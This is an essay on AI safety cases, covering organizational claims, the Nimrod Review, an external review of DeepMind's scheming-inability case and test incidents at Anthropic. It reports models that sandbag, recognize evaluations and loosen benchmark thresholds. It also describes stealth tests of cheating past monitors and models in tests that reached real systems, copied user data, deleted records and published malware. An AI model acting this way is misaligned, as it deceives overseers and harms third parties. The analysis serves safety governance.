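# AI safety claims that technical evidence cannot establish and organizations must stand behind

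## Safety cases and the kinds of claim they contain

A safety claim is a statement that some harm from an AI system is absent, unlikely or under control. AI companies make such claims when they release a model, and usually back them with technical evidence, meaning evidence from testing or inspecting the model, its code or its logs. For instance, a company might hire specialists to try to get a new model to give dangerous instructions, then publish how often they succeeded. But many safety claims are about the company, and testing the model cannot show whether they are true. Examples are that its staff will notice when something goes wrong, that its executives will hold back a release that fails a test, and that the promise on its website this year will still bind it next year.

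Safety cases contain both sorts of claim. A safety case is a written argument that uses evidence to show why people can treat a system as safe for a stated use in a stated setting. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, takes its version of the definition from a Ministry of Defence (MOD) standard. Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha explosion in 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire in 2017. According to Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, a regulator can set the goal, but the people who build and run a plant know best how to reach it, so the regulator asks them to make the argument. They also bear the burden of proof. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), which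 applies the method to the most capable general-purpose models, starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe.

### From claim to evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three connected parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement, such as "the model cannot carry out this kind of cyberattack". Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, typically a set of test results. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. If ten specialists spend a month trying to get a working attack out of a model and fail, that result is evidence. To conclude that the model cannot carry out the attack, someone has to argue that the specialists were as good as real attackers, that a month was long enough and that the model performed as well as it could.

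The argument linking evidence to a claim is easy to leave out. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) identifies a published AI safety case framework that cites evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, but gives no argument connecting the two.

Buhl, Sett and colleagues sketch a small example of a safety case. The objective is that the system has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The argument is that the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried, because it falls short of a list of capability "red lines". The evidence includes a report on capability tests, a report from external red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) and a record of how experts chose the red lines. The scope sets out the conditions under which the argument holds, which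 are that anyone with a free online account can use the model, and that an AI assistant monitors activity and flags suspected violations to staff.

Nothing in the sketch's list of evidence bears on whether this member of staff reads the flags or has the authority to act on them. Buhl, Sett and colleagues offer the sketch only as an illustration and do not claim that it would be sufficient, so the omission is hardly a mistake. But it shows how easily a claim about people can become a background condition in a safety case.

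The developer normally writes the safety case, a reviewer inside or outside the company looks for flaws in it, and a decision-maker such as a board or a regulator acts on it. A safety case covers one system, whereas a safety framework covers all of a developer's systems. The framework is the developer's published rules for testing its models and for what it will do when they reach dangerous capabilities. Safety cases are still an immature method for frontier AI. In the AISI article *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to write a full and correct one.

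### Three kinds of claim

Take the top-level claim that a developer most wants to make, "this model can be deployed without severe harm". To defend it, the developer has to defend at least three narrower claims:

- The model, as it stands today, cannot give a novice serious help with building a biological weapon.
- The product will stay within that limit as users attack it and as the developer updates it.
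- If the limit fails anyway, the developer will notice and will restrict access in time.

The claim about today's model concerns a fixed object, so testers can repeat an experiment on it and a rival team can in principle check the result.

The claim about the product is harder to establish because a deployed system consists of a model and its instructions, tools and filters, any of which can change. Lee and colleagues point out that older engineering practice assumed a system would stay much as it was when inspectors approved it. With AI, users discover new behaviour after release. A vendor may also update its model without telling a hospital or bank that has built on it, whose earlier test results then come from a version no longer in use.

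The claim about the developer's response is an organizational claim, meaning that it concerns what people and institutions do or will do. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) contains an unusually explicit one. A hypothetical developer keeps a red team searching for new jailbreaks (ways of getting a model past its safeguards) after release. If the estimated risk rises, the developer has a one-month "grace period" to improve its defences. If the risk stays high, it "may" restrict access, which is a weaker commitment than "will". In the worst case analysed, an attack fully defeats the safeguards and nobody can fix it. The argument that risk stays low then depends entirely on the developer cutting off its own users' access within weeks.

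A claim is of this kind if it could turn out false while every fact about the model stayed the same. Suppose two companies run identical copies of one model with identical filters, and the same jailbreak appears at both. At one company, the head of safety shuts off access in three weeks. At the other, the sales team persuades the chief executive to wait until the end of the quarter. The claim "the developer will restrict access within a month" is true of the first company and false of the second. By contrast, "the model cannot help a novice build a weapon" has to be true of both copies or of neither.

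"Every fact about the model" has to include how the model and its filters would respond to inputs nobody has tried yet. Otherwise an undiscovered jailbreak would count as a failure of management, when it is a weakness in the product.

Claims about a changing product tend to combine technical claims with claims about what an organization will do. "The safeguards will still work in six months" is partly a technical claim about how a later version will behave, and partly a claim that someone will test that version before release and will not ship it if it fails. Claims about human oversight are similarly mixed. A hospital might say that its doctors will catch an AI system's mistakes, but Habli, Hawkins and colleagues note that people who do not feel safe disagreeing with the system cannot oversee it properly. Two hospitals with the same software could therefore get very different results under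 different managers.

### Claims that nobody can verify yet, and claims that are not about the model

One reason testing falls short is that current methods cannot establish some claims about models. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that behavioural tests can show that a model has a capability, or put bounds on its bias, but cannot show that it has no hidden objective. A model that conceals an objective during testing produces the same test results as a model that never had one. They call a safety claim "fragile" when outsiders cannot reproduce the check, or when the evidence is of the wrong sort to support the claim, though such a claim may still be true.

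This limit may well shrink. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which researchers read a model's internal activity and caught 95–99% of its deceptive responses, while wrongly flagging 1% of the honest ones. Part of the remaining obstacle is that independent verifiers rarely get to see a model's internals.

No instrument that examines only a model can establish what the company will do. Even if an instrument could predict exactly how a given model would behave in any situation, its user would still not know whether the company will release that model or a hurried successor, report an accident, or keep paying for its safety team.

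Confusing the two limits leads to bad remedies. A developer that treats hidden objectives as a matter of trust excuses itself from research it ought to do. A regulator cannot learn from more benchmarks whether anyone at the company can stop a launch.

Staffing records, emergency drills and the handling of past incidents are still evidence of what a company will do next, and AISI expects safety cases to include evidence about the AI company's own organization. How much weight this evidence should carry is disputed. Feakins and colleagues criticize an earlier AISI paper for implying that arguments from organizational culture matter only for weaker systems. They suspect that the more capable and opaque a system is, the more its safety depends on the organization running it. That seems right for the one-month promise, which matters most when the model is dangerous and its safeguards have failed.

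In practice, there is little evidence behind safety claims. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites an OECD analysis of 20 organizations, few of which systematically checked whether their documented controls matched what happened in the real world. Other studies it cites found that even leading firms often had no system for connecting incidents to their safety documents. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for independent audits, no mechanism exists for confirming with confidence that AI companies' safety claims are accurate.

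### What it means to underwrite a claim

A company that cannot prove a claim in advance can still underwrite it rather than merely assert it. To underwrite a claim is to accept responsibility for it and bear a loss if it turns out to be false. The term is familiar from insurance, where an underwriter cannot prove that a ship will reach port but promises to pay if it does not.

A developer asserts the promise to restrict access within a month by publishing it on a website. If the month passes and nothing happens, the developer suffers some embarrassment. To underwrite the promise, the developer would have to name an accountable owner, meaning a person or body with the authority to decide and the duty to answer for the decision. It would also have to define when the month begins and what level of risk counts as high, and face a consequence for failure, such as damages under a contract or a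 fine under a law. Proof that the developer had kept the promise would be available only once the month was over.

An underwritten claim can still turn out false, but underwriting changes what the company has reason to do beforehand and what other people can do afterwards. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) explains why someone has to take on this responsibility when an AI system is the one acting. In its example, an AI agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation could loosen a numerical tolerance so that the run finishes, hiding the fault. A scientist who knowingly did that would be aware of risking a career, but the agent has no career to lose. Engineers can retrain it or switch it off, but these are repairs to a machine, and the consequences fall on the people and institutions around it.

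DeBardeleben accepts much of the argument that this is no problem because the law already holds companies responsible for their products. But DeBardeleben says liability has to take the form of working controls before the agent acts, such as limits on what it can change and a record that someone will review. Otherwise, liability arrives "mainly as a postmortem fact".

The penalty also has to be large enough to matter. A company can treat a fine as a fee if it is smaller than the revenue from staying open. No company could come close to paying for the worst harms, so a promise to pay afterwards is worth little, and the power to intervene early is worth much more. Underwriting is also a poor substitute for proof when proof is available. For example, nobody should accept an engineer's personal guarantee that a bridge is safe in place of the load calculations.

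### The Nimrod Review

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded six minutes after the first fire warning, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most likely overflowed during the refuelling and met a hot pipe, in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no fire suppression system. The Ministry of Defence and its contractors had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before.

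The Defence Secretary asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate, and Parliament received his report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), that October. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases of the safety case. The MOD's Nimrod project team carried out the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in the executive summary, which a training company has reposted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

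BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards in the safety case "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and deliberately hid the scale of this from its customer at the 2004 handover meetings. One of the unfinished entries was Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the hot pipe. The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge of the task. The team did not read BAE's reports carefully, signed off the work, and later rated H73 "Tolerable". QinetiQ also signed off, without reading any of the reports. The officer who signed off the safety case was a wing commander at the time, and had become an air commodore by November 2009, when the London Review of Books published the blog post *Normalisation of Deviance*.

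In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) added that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. Nobody at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's home base, had helped write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed.

Haddon-Cave's main explanation for why so many people let the safety case through was that they already believed its conclusion. The Nimrod had flown for 30 years, so they assumed it was "safe anyway" and treated the safety case as paperwork. The MOD was also going through deep cuts and constant reorganization, and its logistics branch was trying to reduce costs by 20% in five years.

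The danger from the hot pipe was a technical fact, and Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have found it and prevented the loss. The claims that failed were of another kind, such as "the manufacturer has assessed every hazard" and "an independent adviser has checked the work". Their truth did not depend on the condition of the aircraft, and an officer who had only the signatures could not tell that they were false.

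The signatures appeared to show that someone stood behind the claims, but it was hard to say who. Haddon-Cave (2013) recalled in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* that the MOD had become so complex that it was difficult to work out who was responsible for what. But three years after the crash, the Review did hold individuals to account, criticizing ten people by name (Human Factors 101, *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*).

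Habli, Hawkins and colleagues cite the Nimrod as a warning that safety cases can become a bureaucratic exercise, and they acknowledge critics who say that robust evidence for their effectiveness is lacking. Haddon-Cave still thought safety cases invaluable and wanted the MOD to keep them, on stricter terms. He recommended that the military write its own, with a major role for the crews and engineers who use the equipment, and that each type of aircraft have a single short document owned by the regulator. He also wanted to rename them "Risk Cases", because people who set out to show that an aircraft is safe tend to reach that conclusion.

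## Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro and its outside review

In May 2025, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, a research paper by Mary Phuong and eight colleagues. Unlike the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case, who signed it without reading the reports, the outside reviewers of this one read it carefully. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) published their review, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, in April.

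### An argument from inability

Phuong and colleagues addressed scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. Proving that a model has no such goals is very hard, so they argued instead that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not do severe harm even if it had them. They considered its use by staff inside the company, where it might sabotage code or research, or mislead decision-makers.

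Phuong and colleagues argued that a model would need two abilities to cause severe harm in these ways. It would need to match the most skilled humans at stealth, the ability to get around oversight. It would also need basic situational awareness, the ability to work out and use relevant facts about its own deployment. If both are necessary, a model that lacks either one cannot cause the harm, and they concluded from their tests that Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short.

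The requirement of top human stealth comes from a comparison with employees. On this view, ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their employers, so a model under comparable oversight would have to be as stealthy as those few to succeed at sabotage.

Phuong and colleagues wrote five stealth challenges and eleven situational awareness challenges. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which covers a later model, gives an example of each. In the stealth example, the model works as a customer support agent and has to resolve as many tickets as it can. Breaking the rules is faster, but a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalizes them, so the model has to work out when it can cheat. In the awareness example, the task calls for a longer answer than the model's configuration file allows,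 and the model can succeed only by noticing the limit and editing the file. Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly enough on such tests for Phuong and colleagues to call it "almost certainly incapable" of severe harm through scheming.

The claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm is partly a claim about Google, because it depends on how carefully engineers review the model's code changes. If busy engineers approve most changes unread, the model needs far less stealth to get a harmful one through.

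Phuong and colleagues acknowledged that people might review AI-written code, because of its volume, less closely than human code, and that economic incentives might lead the developer to accept weaker oversight. Safety engineers call a specific reason to doubt a step in a safety case a defeater, and no test of the model could remove these two.

### What the reviewers did and found

Six people carried out the review, each working about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months. Between them they knew safety engineering, machine learning and AI governance, though some had never worked on a safety case. Google DeepMind clarified its top-level claim before they began and was able to comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the reviewers relied on published documents.

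The reviewers first read the safety case separately to avoid influencing one another. Then they checked each step of the logic, listed ways in which an internal model could cause harm, and built "counter-cases", which are structured arguments that the conclusion does not follow. They tried to show that the system was unsafe, to offset the bias of authors who hope to show the opposite. Robin Bloomfield, a co-author of the review, helped invent their method, Assurance 2.0, so the reviewers had some stake in finding it useful.

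The reviewers found that the safety case lacked some basic details. Phuong and colleagues had set no threshold for "severe harm", so the reviewers set it at more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. The case also left unclear whether "internal deployment" meant use within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees, and whether it covered the bare model or the model together with its tools, memory and monitors. The reviewers' own diagram of a deployed system had eleven components, including a human reviewer, access controls and incident response (the process for detecting, stopping and correcting a failure), but the tests examined only the language model.

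The other components matter because they can supply abilities that the model lacks. A system prompt may include details of where the model is running, so the model doesn't have to work this out. The software that links the model's actions may produce a harmful sequence in which no single step looks suspicious.

Barrett and colleagues count the eleven awareness tests as about three distinct ones. Nine required the model to realize that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file, and the other two involved repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs. A model could also fail the tests because it gave up too soon or used tools poorly, even if it understood its situation.

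The reviewers weighed each result by asking how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. A model with little stealth would probably fail the stealth tests, and a very stealthy one would probably do better, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures moderately confirm that it lacked top human-level stealth on those tasks. The reviewers found only weak confirmation of the more important claim, that it lacked the stealth to do harm in a real deployment, because a model that could do harm with the right tools, permissions and memory might have failed the same tests. They reached the same two conclusions about situational awareness.

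The stealth tests that required the model to cover its tracks or get forbidden content past an automated monitor were informative. Another stealth test, of whether models could manipulate people's decisions, was much less reassuring because models swayed the decision without detection 35–56% of the time.

The reviewers were most critical of the comparison with employees. Phuong and colleagues had cited "threat modelling and examples" for the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, but the reviewers found neither in the paper and offered counterexamples. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. In August 2012 a bad software deployment caused the trading firm Knight Capital to send more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lose over $460 million.

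These examples are less decisive than they look, because both were accidents and Knight's loss is less than half the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. Phuong and colleagues could reply that they meant deliberate sabotage. But if a bad change can pass ordinary review by accident, a model could submit the same change deliberately and call it an accident afterwards. It would then need a plausible excuse more than exceptional stealth.

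### Four gaps that test scores cannot fill

One of the three counter-cases challenges the quality of the tests, and another challenges the assumption that human oversight works. The third would apply even if the tests and oversight were excellent. Barrett and colleagues argue that testing the product alone cannot justify deploying a system capable of severe harm, because confidence also depends on how an organization builds, checks and manages the system.

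Older industries work on this principle. Feakins and colleagues point out that engineers need more than crash-free tests to call an aircraft safe. The safety argument includes tests, such as firing birds at engine parts, but it also covers decisions made throughout design and development.

The reviewers identify four gaps in the published safety case and hold that any one of them is enough to undermine confidence in a deployment. They could assess only what Google published, and Google may have had other evidence.

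Developers update their models between major releases, and test results for one version may not hold for the next. Useful evidence would link each result to an exact copy of the model and show that the company released that copy. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares AI companies, records that Anthropic ran its final safety evaluations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the version it released. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind ran the stealth and awareness tests on "a similar earlier version" and relied on general capability tests to conclude that the final version was not materially different.

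That conclusion may well have been right, but it was a judgement, and the company's rules leave plenty of room for judgement. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a full reassessment of a later version only if it has meaningful new capabilities and the company believes that these could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. An outsider could check how good these judgements are by running the full tests on a sample of versions that the company had exempted from reassessment and counting the unexpected results. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) suggests a related measure, the rate at which deployed systems get worse after an update.

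**Integrity of the test infrastructure.** The software that runs the tests may be faulty, or the model may have tampered with it. Tampering is possible because companies use their models to write and review code, possibly including the code that tests later models. The reviewers describe a scenario in which a model slightly loosens the scoring threshold in a safety benchmark, a person who trusts the model approves the change, and months later a more dangerous successor passes. They rate the plausibility of this kind of sabotage as low to moderate, but rising. They also describe a test environment that someone has carelessly left open to the internet. Later in 2026, Anthropic and Meta both acknowledged that models under test had reached real companies' systems.

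The best evidence here would come from an independent team rerunning a sample of the tests on its own machines. Logs could record which people and AI agents changed the test code. The company could also run the tests on a model it already knows has a dangerous ability. If the tests miss that ability, nobody should trust a negative result on a new model.

A stealth test cannot show that Google will keep its oversight strong when a competitor is about to launch. The reviewers wanted a defined route for raising concerns and someone with the authority to veto a release. The governance section of Google DeepMind's 2026 framework is one paragraph long and describes responsibilities as "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization". Google DeepMind leaves the decision to accept a risk to "the appropriate governance function". The framework names no committee or executive,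 and nobody who could overrule the business side.

An organization chart would help a little, but written thresholds at which a release must stop would help more, especially with a record of what happened when a model came close to one. That record would include who objected, how long the decision took and whether the launch date moved. An outsider would probably learn more from one costly delay than from years of smooth approvals, because a record without a single veto could mean that nothing dangerous came up or that nobody dared to object. Kasneci and Kasneci make a similar point about human reviewers who approve almost everything an AI system produces.

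**Safety culture and competence.** This gap concerns whether the testers are qualified, whether staff can report mistakes without being punished, and whether the company learns from its incidents. The reviewers' example comes from the safety case itself, where Phuong and colleagues wrote that their human baselines "should be taken with a pinch of salt" and that some thresholds were "somewhat arbitrary". Barrett and colleagues say a proper competence process would have caught such weaknesses before anyone used the results as safety evidence. That seems a little unfair, because researchers who can publish such remarks under their own names work somewhere that tolerates candour, which is modest evidence of a good culture.

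Stronger evidence would include training records, near-miss reports and records of how the company responded to them. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model document from an AI evaluation organization, has headings for qualified evaluation teams, adequate resources and a healthy risk culture. Some of this can be measured. Kasneci and Kasneci, for instance, propose planting errors in the material that human reviewers check and counting how many the reviewers catch. Near-miss reports are harder to interpret, because frightened employees file very few. An auditor would have to compare the reports with the system's logs to see how many incidents went unreported.

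### How many tests would be enough?

The reviewers also doubt that any feasible amount of black-box testing could support the claim by itself. Safety engineers typically want failure probabilities of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm, and the reviewers know of no case where black-box testing alone has demonstrated this for a conventional safety-critical system.

If a system fails each trial independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n, this is very close to 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3. Any failure rate above the bound would produce at least one failure in n trials more than 95% of the time.

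Google DeepMind gave most of its models 50 attempts at each stealth and awareness challenge. If a model fails all 50 attempts, the upper bound on its success rate is about 6%. A model that succeeds about once in every 17 attempts could therefore produce this result, which offers little reassurance if the model will get thousands of chances. Lowering the bound to one in a thousand takes 3,000 attempts without a success, and lowering it to one in a billion takes about three billion. If the model succeeds even once, the number needed for the one-in-a-billion bound rises to about 4.7 billion.

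Running three billion trials is less impractical for software than for jet engines, because testers can run many copies at once. If each trial took a minute, ten thousand copies of a model would finish in about seven months. By then the company would probably have replaced the model, and the bound holds only for the version tested. To apply it to an updated version, someone has to argue that the update changed nothing important, which again depends on how the company controls changes.

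A more serious difficulty is that the trials must represent real use. Three billion variations on a configuration-file puzzle would provide little evidence about the model's behavior on other tasks. The model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Google's models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios, and that Gemini typically acted more safely when it correctly recognized an evaluation. A failure rate from tests could therefore understate the rate in deployment, and running more of the same tests would not correct the error.

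Phuong and colleagues could answer that they were arguing about the model's ability, not estimating a failure rate, and that showing inability does not always take billions of trials. Someone who fails 50 times to jump a one-metre fence is not going to clear a two-metre one. But this reasoning works only if the tests are easier than actual sabotage. One of the defeaters that Phuong and colleagues list is that their tests may be too hard, or too specific, to indicate what a model could do in practice. A model might fail them and still manage some easier act of sabotage.

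### Evidence from inside the model

Even unlimited testing would not solve the problem Seth and Sankarapu describe, in which a model with a hidden objective produces the same test record as a model without one. They reject the analogy with aviation and medicine, where regulators accept probabilistic evidence, because physics and chemistry limit how an aircraft or a drug can fail, and frontier AI has no comparable limits yet.

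The Gemini safety case is especially vulnerable to this objection because its tests measured the same abilities that a model would need to cheat on them. A model that could recognize a test and fail it convincingly would look just like one that could do neither. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. Phuong and colleagues listed it as a weakness but did nothing to rule it out. Google DeepMind has since given the subject more space, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse.

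Seth and Sankarapu propose adding three kinds of evidence from inside the model to assess claims, for example that a model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons.

- A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. It would have to predict which prompts involve such a request.
- Activation patching interferes with parts of that activity, to find the components without which the refusals collapse.
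- A comparison of the model before and after safety training would check that the mechanism arose in that training rather than earlier.

They want to test this in a voluntary pilot. An independent verifier would reproduce all three results inside a secure computing environment to keep the developer's model secret. A body independent of the developer would set minimum scores beforehand, and the verifier would publish the outcome even if the results did not hold up. They think parts of this are feasible today for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They call the full procedure aspirational for models above about 405 billion parameters.

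Their best evidence that examining a model's internal workings helps is a blind game in which teams looked for a hidden objective in a model. Teams with access to the data and to interpretability tools, which are methods for this kind of examination, clearly beat a team that had neither, so the result does not isolate the value of the tools.

The pilot also fits the problem poorly, because it accepts only claims that a verifier can check on held-out examples, such as whether the model refuses a type of request. A verifier can't check "This model has no hidden objectives" that way, because nobody has a list of the objectives it might be hiding. The deception probe that caught 95–99% of deceptive responses comes closer to something a verifier could check, but its 1% false-alarm rate would be a burden in daily use. If one response in a million were deceptive, the probe would raise about 10,000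 false alarms for each deception it caught.

Seth and Sankarapu think the strongest objection is that internal evidence could become as fragile as the evidence it supplements. A probe can give reproducible results without measuring what matters. They hope that agreement among three different methods would make such errors less likely. They think that if the pilot fails, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to prove rather than accept weaker proof.

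If the methods work, they would help most with the integrity of the tests, because a reliable probe for deception might reveal that a model had failed a test on purpose. Reproduction by an outside verifier would also catch some ordinary mistakes, but it would not fix a test environment with an open internet connection, which is a fault in the company's network rather than in the model.

Internal evidence could also help with version control. A company might compare the relevant mechanism before and after each update and find a change that its general benchmarks missed. Someone would still have to run the comparison before every release and hold back any version that failed.

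Studying Gemini's internal activity could do little to address the other two gaps, which are whether anyone at Google had the power to cancel the launch and whether staff were afraid to report mistakes. The activity would look the same either way. At most, clearer evidence of danger would help by making it more embarrassing for executives to go ahead, but only if somebody showed them the evidence.

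### What the case was for, and who should sign it

Google DeepMind published the safety case voluntarily and released its tests for others to use. The reviewers call its argument unusually explicit for the field and attribute its shortcomings to the state of the field rather than to one company. Many of the defeaters they list came from Phuong and colleagues. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that developers might publish less if they expect openness to lead to a detailed three-month review.

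The company may also never have meant the case to justify a release. Its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the paper, but the reviewers could not tell whether anyone had relied on it when deciding to deploy the model. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory and gives no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. The reviewers chose to judge the case by the standards for a deployment decision. If the paper was only a sketch of a method, several of their complaints, such as the one about the missing hazard log, are much weaker.

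This defence was weaker by November 2025. Outside testers had found that Gemini 3 Pro showed a "substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google DeepMind judged this very unlikely to cause severe harm, arguing that the model was not capable enough at stealth and situational awareness. The company still called the approach exploratory, but it was now using the argument to dismiss a worrying result about a model it was releasing. A research idea can become part of a safety decision in this way without anyone formally approving it for that use.

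The April 2026 framework sets a "tracked" level for stealth and situational awareness. Once a model reaches it, Google DeepMind promises to assess the remaining risk periodically. The framework requires a safety case only at its higher, "critical" levels, which no longer cover stealth.

Somebody also has to decide what to do about the weaknesses that remain. Phuong and colleagues listed the weaknesses in their safety case but expected its conclusion to hold for the model's immediate successors over the next four months. They did not estimate how much risk the weaknesses left or explain why it was acceptable. Feakins and colleagues describe an established practice in which a "risk owner" decides whether to accept such a risk or spend more on reducing it. The nine researchers who wrote the safety case paper cannot accept a risk on Google's behalf.

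Barrett and colleagues recommend that when a company bases a deployment decision on a safety case, it should name itself as the author instead of individual employees, because the company takes responsibility for the release. They also note a practical benefit. People find it uncomfortable to give and receive harsh criticism, and a reviewer can criticize a corporate document more freely than a colleague's work.

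A corporate signature can leave responsibility unclear. Several organizations put their names to the Nimrod safety case, and it was still difficult to work out who was responsible for what. The recommendation is sounder if it covers only authorship, so that the company signs the argument while a named person inside it accepts the remaining risk and has the power to refuse. Kasneci and Kasneci similarly call for named responsibility for the safety of the whole deployed system. Google DeepMind's safety case listed nine authors but didn't say who owned the risk.

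## Safety tests that reached real systems at Anthropic and Meta

In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model from Anthropic, broke into outside systems during a test that Anthropic believed was sealed off. In April, Barrett and colleagues warned about this kind of accident, in which a test environment is carelessly left open to the internet. Anthropic did not find out about the January break-in until August.

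Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes this incident and three others. All four took place in tests built by Irregular, a company that several AI developers hire to measure how well their models can hack. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a target machine to retrieve hidden data, the "flag". Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines online. The models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models, so that the tests would measure their full ability.

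The four incidents comprised seven test runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work. In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it before the repository's security tools removed it within an hour. An internal research model broke into a third organization's application. The January model also broke into third parties' systems.

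### How the incidents came to light

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing its own records on 23 July, and it stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs, identified three incidents by 24 July, contacted Irregular and the three affected organizations on 27 July, and went public on 30 July.

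That was quick, but it only shows how Anthropic behaves once it is looking for problems. Nobody noticed that test machines were online until about six months after the January attack. Neither of the two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had noticed that it had been attacked.

The July search also missed the January incident. Anthropic had relied on AI agents for the search, and they overlooked a set of transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) from runs that also had internet access. Staff discovered the incident in August, when they came across those transcripts while assembling files for METR, which Anthropic had asked to investigate independently.

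Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first automated pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe, but even a search this large could have missed some. A search that catches each incident with probability p catches all four known ones with probability p⁴, which is still 5% when p is about 0.47. Finding all four is therefore compatible with missing about half of such cases, and any unknown ones may be harder to spot.

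### Why nobody noticed for six months

*Addressing Recent Incidents*, by the contractor Irregular, explains why the attacks were hard to see. A model in a hacking test is supposed to behave suspiciously, so ordinary monitoring tools flag most of its legitimate work. Attacks on real targets happened in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Irregular typically had 48 to 72 hours to complete a round of thousands of simulations.

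Anthropic had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts, which is a poor way to find something this rare. Six of the 141,006 runs attacked a real organization, so a random sample containing a fraction s of the runs has a 1 − (1 − s)⁶ chance of including at least one of them. That chance is about 6% for a 1% sample, and even a 10% sample would miss all six about 53% of the time.

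An engineer who tried to open a public web page from one of the affected machines would have found the fault in a minute, without catching an attack.

Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and had no established process for verifying that configuration. In the spring it had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and tightened security on its own computing clusters, but it says this effort missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

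Anthropic attributes the open connection to a "misunderstanding" between itself and Irregular, and Irregular now plans a clearer process for documenting each test's setup and agreeing on it with customers. Apparently the two companies had no shared description clear enough for checking the machines. Anthropic wrote the statement telling Claude it had no internet access, but Irregular built the environment that determined whether this was true, so each could easily have assumed that the other had checked.

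### How the developers divided responsibility

In its July disclosure, Anthropic named Irregular but also listed checks that both companies could have made, such as testing every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs live. It said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which commits it to making the repairs but does not say who was at fault. Anthropic also did not say who at either company had been responsible for the environment.

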